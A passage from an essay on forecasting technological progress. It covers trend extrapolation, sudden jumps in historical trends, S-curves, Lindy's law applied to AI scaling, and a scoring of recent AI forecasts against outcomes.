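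They then forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Even with 33 years of data, the range was wide. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.8 in either direction. They gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

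The results probably make trends look somewhat more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster halfway through those records would not have known which technologies to drop.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. In this sample, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year on that scale, faster than DNA sequencing, which had the highest rate in the sample at 0.84. If the relation held at that rate, a typical yearly shock would be a factor of 2.5, and a two-year forecast from six years of data would typically be off by a factor of seven. This is only a rough guide, because the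 relation describes costs and METR's points lay closer to their trend line than the relation implies.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts (2015), a research group, looked for the cases that such models predict worst. At each new data point in 38 technological trends, it extended past progress as a straight line or an exponential, then measured any jump above the forecast as the number of extra years the old trend would have needed to reach that point. If a record rises by one metre a year and a new structure beats the forecast by 50 metres, the jump is 50 years.

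Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. These are five of them:

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 years |
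| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| The ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 years |

The size of a jump depends on the curve chosen for the earlier data. British warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. If ships in general followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterward.

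Some jumps came from gradual progress that did not yet show up in the record. Aircraft became steadily faster after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to do it. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace notes that someone who followed the trend in rockets could similarly have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles made in 1957. AI abilities that require a whole answer to be right can appear suddenly for the same reason.

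AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. But its researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* instead takes 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia and judges that 12 made a big jump. It assumes that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8% of the 50. This sample is less biased, but the judgements rest mostly on one encyclopedia article per technology.

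How often a trend jumps also depends on what it measures. AI Impacts' 16 trends in single product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Its six trends in a product's main performance averaged 0.3, with no large jumps. This resembles the contrast in AI between average loss, which is usually smooth, and scores on single tasks.

Changes in the pace of progress may matter more to forecasters than the jumps themselves. The pace changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking, but it matches what Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

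### The uneven history of neural networks

The history of neural networks doesn't resemble any of the standard curves. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began work on the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and puts the input in one class if the total is above zero and in the other if it isn't.

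A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights can't learn the rule "one or the other, but not both". With weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs that are on | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | b ≤ 0 |
| Only the first | Yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| Only the second | Yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| Both | No | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

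Research on neural networks continued in the 1970s, but it was far from the centre of AI. Funders of AI research lost interest more than once, and in 1984 researchers began calling such periods AI winters. Interest in networks revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust the weights in every layer. This made it practical to train networks that can learn the "not both" rule. By the 2000s, many researchers preferred other methods.

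The turning point came in a contest to label photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2011, every team still got at least 25% wrong. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other entry got at least 25% wrong.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The lowest error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen by at most 3.2 points between 2010 and 2011, and at that rate the drop from 25% to 16.4% would have taken almost three years instead of one. By this measure AlexNet was only slightly early, though it changed the direction of the field. The comparison covers only two years of a new contest and leaves out the earlier decades, when neural networks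 achieved much less.

An S-curve drawn in the 1970s would have correctly shown progress levelling off for single-layer perceptrons, but it would have been wrong about neural networks in general. AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on graphics chips, depended on decades of progress in hardware. A chart of neural network results alone would have left out that progress, much as the transatlantic record left out aircraft before 1919.

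### "Every exponential becomes a sigmoid"

We can expect an S-curve without any theory of intelligence, because growth uses things up, whether money, chips, good text or easy ideas. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-curves and argues that anything subject to competition has natural limits or meets diminishing returns. It also cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so that steady progress takes more and more researchers. The largest AI training runs can't outgrow the supply of new chips for ever. In this form the argument is sound, and current growth rates won't last indefinitely.

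It doesn't show where the ceiling is, however. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. Use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had said the figure was only notional, but an S-curve should work well for a share of the population, which can't exceed 100%. Even a ceiling derived from physics can be wrong. Physicists took the theory of superconductivity to rule out superconductors that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until the 1987 material superconducted at over 90.

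In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, listed forecasters who had predicted a bend too early. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast in its yearly outlook that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but for years it didn't. Alexander ranks the Wharton sigmoid for METR's time horizons first. He chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they show that forecasters often predict a bend too early, but not how often a predicted bend arrives on time.

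His own example of a real S-curve, the airspeed record, shows how little the shape would have helped a forecaster. Three or four generations of engine each improved and then reached their limits. The last took the record to about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed because nobody was willing to pay for a faster successor. The curve also steepened before it levelled off. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965.

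| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the old pace in 1956 | About 140 mph faster by 1965 | About 1,160 mph faster |
| Extends the new pace in 1965 | Over 7,000 mph faster by now | The record soon stopped rising |

A forecaster who expected an S-curve in 1956, after half a century of steady gains in airspeed, would have done worse than one who used a straight line. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that individual technologies follow S-curves, but that each builds on the one before, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Airspeed rose through such a succession of technologies for a time. It then stopped rising for economic as well as technical reasons, which a forecaster could not have inferred from the earlier points on the curve.

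### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For trends that nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which is that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is likely to erupt again within the hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to.

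The rule follows from assuming that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted a years will last at least t more only if that share is no more than a/(a + t), so

P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The same formula gives 50% within seven years, 75% within 21 and 90% within 63.

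Seven years is therefore the median of the remaining time. Alexander also says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but the formula has no finite average. The average would be the sum of the chances that the trend still holds in each future year, and these chances shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

The answer also depends on what counts as the trend:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
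|---|---|---|
| The perceptron, 1957 | 69 years | 3% |
| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster rise in the ECI, April 2024 | 2 years | about 50% |

All three starting dates are defensible, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. It also assumes that the question is asked at a random moment in the trend, which is doubtful. People start asking when a trend will end once it has become striking, and that may happen at a particular stage of the trend.

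Many processes also become more likely to end as they get older. The rule gives a 70-year-old even odds of living past 140, which we reject because we know how long people live. A trend that uses up a limited resource may likewise be closer to its end the longer it has run. If a trend had the same chance of ending every year, its age wouldn't matter once we knew that chance.

The rule doesn't predict the direction of a change, either. The rise in the ECI became steeper in 2024, and the pace of airspeed records sped up before it slowed down. The 22% chance that the present trend ends therefore includes the chance of faster progress as well as of a plateau.

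Forecasters of AI do have some evidence to examine, including chip supply, spending and the record of other technologies. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 23 showed no sharp change of pace, some of them over very long periods. Alexander's rule is most useful as a challenge to people who predict a plateau on a particular date. He asks them either to present a model of the process or to explain why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. The same challenge applies to anyone who is sure the trend will continue.

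### Choosing the history

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about the history of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology itself. A person's forecast depends on whether they think a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far into the past and future they are willing to extrapolate, and whether they expect innovations to outpace the obstacles to further progress. In their view, science can't prove any answer to these questions.

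Kurzweil and Modis read the long history of growing complexity differently, even though Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil sees an exponential, and Modis sees the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil says they differ only on how long the curves will take to level off. The algebra of the sigmoid implies that data from the rising part of the curve can't show who is right.

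Longer histories don't necessarily make better forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams developed a general law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Von Foerster's population curve, fitted to two thousand years of data, reached infinity in 2026.

Fisher and Severini's claim is strongest for forecasts that cover many decades and rely on analogy, and weaker for forecasts with a stated scale and date. The Wharton sigmoid, for example, failed within weeks of publication, regardless of anyone's views about history. Even the contest between innovations and obstacles can be partly settled by measurement, because it corresponds to the returns parameter in models of AI-assisted research.

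### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

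| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | METR's horizon at 80% success reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
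| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Company leaders | Various events within six months | Mostly within six to 18 months |

The last row is Todd's rule of thumb, not a count of separate predictions. *AI 2027* was still among the most accurate forecasts, since events overall moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The errors were not all in the same direction. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

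Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were wrong. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On the logistic scale behind the ECI, going from 2% to 4% is an increase of 0.71, which is close to the 0.81 for going from 10% to 20% and far more than the 0.20 for going from 10% to 12%.

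How accurate AI forecasts look depends on which ones someone scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, four were misses. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and five forecasts is a tiny sample, but extreme predictions attract attention and are more likely to be too high.

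Groups of forecasters aren't consistently cautious or bold either. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected AI to beat top human forecasters on one benchmark by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. A July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

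Todd's results are good evidence that many people's estimates were too low and their ranges too narrow. They are weaker evidence of a lasting bias, because the faster pace after 2024 raised mathematics scores, task lengths and revenue together, so the misses were not independent. If shared surprises are as likely to be upward as downward, most forecasts will be too low in half of all periods even without a bias, however many forecasts there are. Showing a lasting bias would take results from several separate periods.

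A forecaster who has just guessed too low still has reason to raise the next forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the next forecast starts from the level actually reached, and 63% of the surprise carries over into the following year's growth but not into growth in later years. A year that beats the trend by 10% would raise the next year's expected growth by about 6 percentage points. Part of this carry-over may come from averaging costs over each year. Nobody has shown that AI benchmarks behave similarly.

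By the end of 2025, Todd had fully adopted the faster trend, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A forecaster who adopted the faster trend in airspeed after 1956 would also have done well for about nine years.
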